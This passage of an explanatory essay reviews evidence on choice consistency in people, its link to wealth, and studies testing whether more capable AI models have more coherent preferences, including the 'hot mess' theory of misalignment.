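Even so, people did far better than chance. Simulated participants who chose at random averaged 0.659, according to Choi and colleagues' appendix, which is 22 points below the average for real participants. Of the real participants, 23% made no inconsistent choices. Differences between groups were much smaller. People with more education scored 2.6 percentage points higher than people with less, those on high incomes scored 3.3 points higher than those on low ones, and younger people scored 5.1 points higher than older people. Students and staff at Berkeley had done better in an earlier experiment, averaging 0.954 over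 50 choices.

### Consistency and wealth

The Dutch participants belonged to a panel that also collects data on household finances. Among 517 households, those whose main financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had about 18% more wealth, after adjusting for differences in income, education, occupation and family.

The link between consistency and wealth has at least three possible explanations. Consistent people may make better financial decisions. Something else, such as intelligence, may make people both consistent and rich. Or wealth may give people the peace of mind to choose carefully.

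Choi and colleagues tried to test the second explanation by adding past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and expected lifespan to their analysis. The link between consistency and wealth hardly changed. Some participants had also taken a short test of whether they stop to check the first answer that comes to mind. Their scores were only weakly correlated with consistency, at 0.19, and including them weakened the link somewhat but did not remove it. Consistent people were also more likely to own a home, which Dutch tax law favours. That is a plausible way for good decisions to make someone richer, but homeowners also get richer whenever house prices rise, however consistent their choices are.

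None of this rules out the third explanation. An experiment that made some people more consistent and followed their wealth for years would be much better evidence. The closest is a randomized programme that helped girls in Malawi stay in school and, according to a 2018 study, made their later choices more consistent. That is evidence that education improves consistency, but not that consistency makes people rich.

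It is also unclear whether consistency is a single ability. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, gave 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain a similar task and compared their scores with their meat and vegetable purchases over two years. The average consistency index was almost the same in both settings, 0.941 and 0.946, but people who were more consistent in the experiment were no more consistent than others in the shop. Among another 302 customers, scores on three experimental tasks were correlated with one another, with coefficients between 0.25 and 0.41.

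The supermarket figures may be a poor measure of ability, though, because purchases can change for reasons other than inconsistency, as when a family buys more meat for a festival. Chen and colleagues could distinguish 77% of participants from random choosers in the experiment, but only 23% in the supermarket. Their result is therefore a good reason to doubt that a laboratory score captures how people choose in general, but weak evidence that no general ability exists.

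### An early stage or a hot mess

Many people in AI safety have thought that more capable agents will outgrow the inconsistency humans show. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this the traditional assumption in the field and rejects it. The usual case for the assumption combines the money-pump argument with the idea that more capable agents will notice their losses and correct the causes.

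The trading experiments support this idea, and the results on education and experience fit it. But people in those experiments corrected particular mistakes that were costing them money. Learning to price two bets doesn't give anyone a single scale on which to rank careers, friends and countries. An agent can also avoid some losses without such a scale. The man who can't rank law against music does so by remembering what he has turned down. So pressure may remove the inconsistencies that lose people money and leave the rest.

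The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein drew the opposite lesson from human beings, who seem to be the cleverest creatures on the planet and are also, in his words, "total hot messes". *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) proposed that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. To test this, he asked volunteers to list 60 AI models, animals and other organisms, famous people and institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single consistent set of goals explains their behaviour. Among living creatures, institutions and AI models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

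Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment and notes that the raters had similar backgrounds and knew him personally. They largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, perhaps because they understood the question differently. He also points out that clever creatures may look incoherent only because we understand fewer of their actions. A crow does many more things than a sea anemone, and an observer may not see the purpose of them all.

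The coherence question also combined several ideas, as a reader objected in the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical essay about later work. Those ideas were having a single fixed goal, having consistent goals and undermining oneself. A woman with a job, three children and a place in a choir has more goals than an anemone, but that doesn't mean she is undermining herself. She would have a reason to change only if she were, for example because choir practice kept making her miss work.

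Even if the ranking is right, less coherent agents may be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests treating effectiveness as roughly an agent's ability multiplied by the share of that ability it uses coherently. By that formula, an agent with an ability of 10 that uses 80% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 8, while one with an ability of 100 that uses 30% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 30.

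The survey records what eleven researchers think of minds and institutions. Nobody in it had to make a choice, so it can't show whether cleverer people behave less consistently. In the Dutch experiment, which did measure choices, more educated people were slightly more consistent.

### Tests on AI models

Several groups have compared AI models of very different ability on the same task. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that more capable models had more coherent preferences when asked which of two outcomes they preferred. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models choose between tasks and then work on the one they chose. More capable models had fewer circular preferences about which questions to answer, with a correlation of −0.67 between ability and circularity. Part of this trend came from models that tended to pick an option because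 of its position on the page. Without the six models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was not statistically significant. For a set of professional tasks, the correlation after the same kind of exclusion was only −0.25.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) questions whether such tests measure coherent values. In its harder test, researchers wrote better and worse versions of each of 146 statements to see whether a model's preferences changed to match. The results tentatively suggest that some smaller models are more coherent than the larger models they learned from.

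Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a group that includes Sohl-Dickstein, gave models the same problems many times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same on every attempt, and variance is the part that changes. Incoherence here means variance divided by total error. On science questions, programming tasks and safety tests, models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but at least as incoherent on the hardest ones.

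This measure can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If a model's error falls from 10 (8 from bias and 2 from variance) to 2 (1 from each), its incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, although its answers vary half as much. The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that a rock would count as extremely coherent. Hägele and colleagues measured mistakes on problems with a correct answer, not preferences, so their findings don't contradict those of Wang and colleagues.

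These tests can't show how ability affects consistency in people. Language models learn from human writing but then go through further training that no person receives, and Wang and colleagues did not give their tasks to people for comparison. The tests still make it harder to treat coherence as one quantity that rises or falls with ability. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' choices among investments fit a highly consistent ranking, yet economically irrelevant details affect those choices. If a model tends to pick the first option listed, for example, a dealer could easily exploit it by listing "swap" before "keep".
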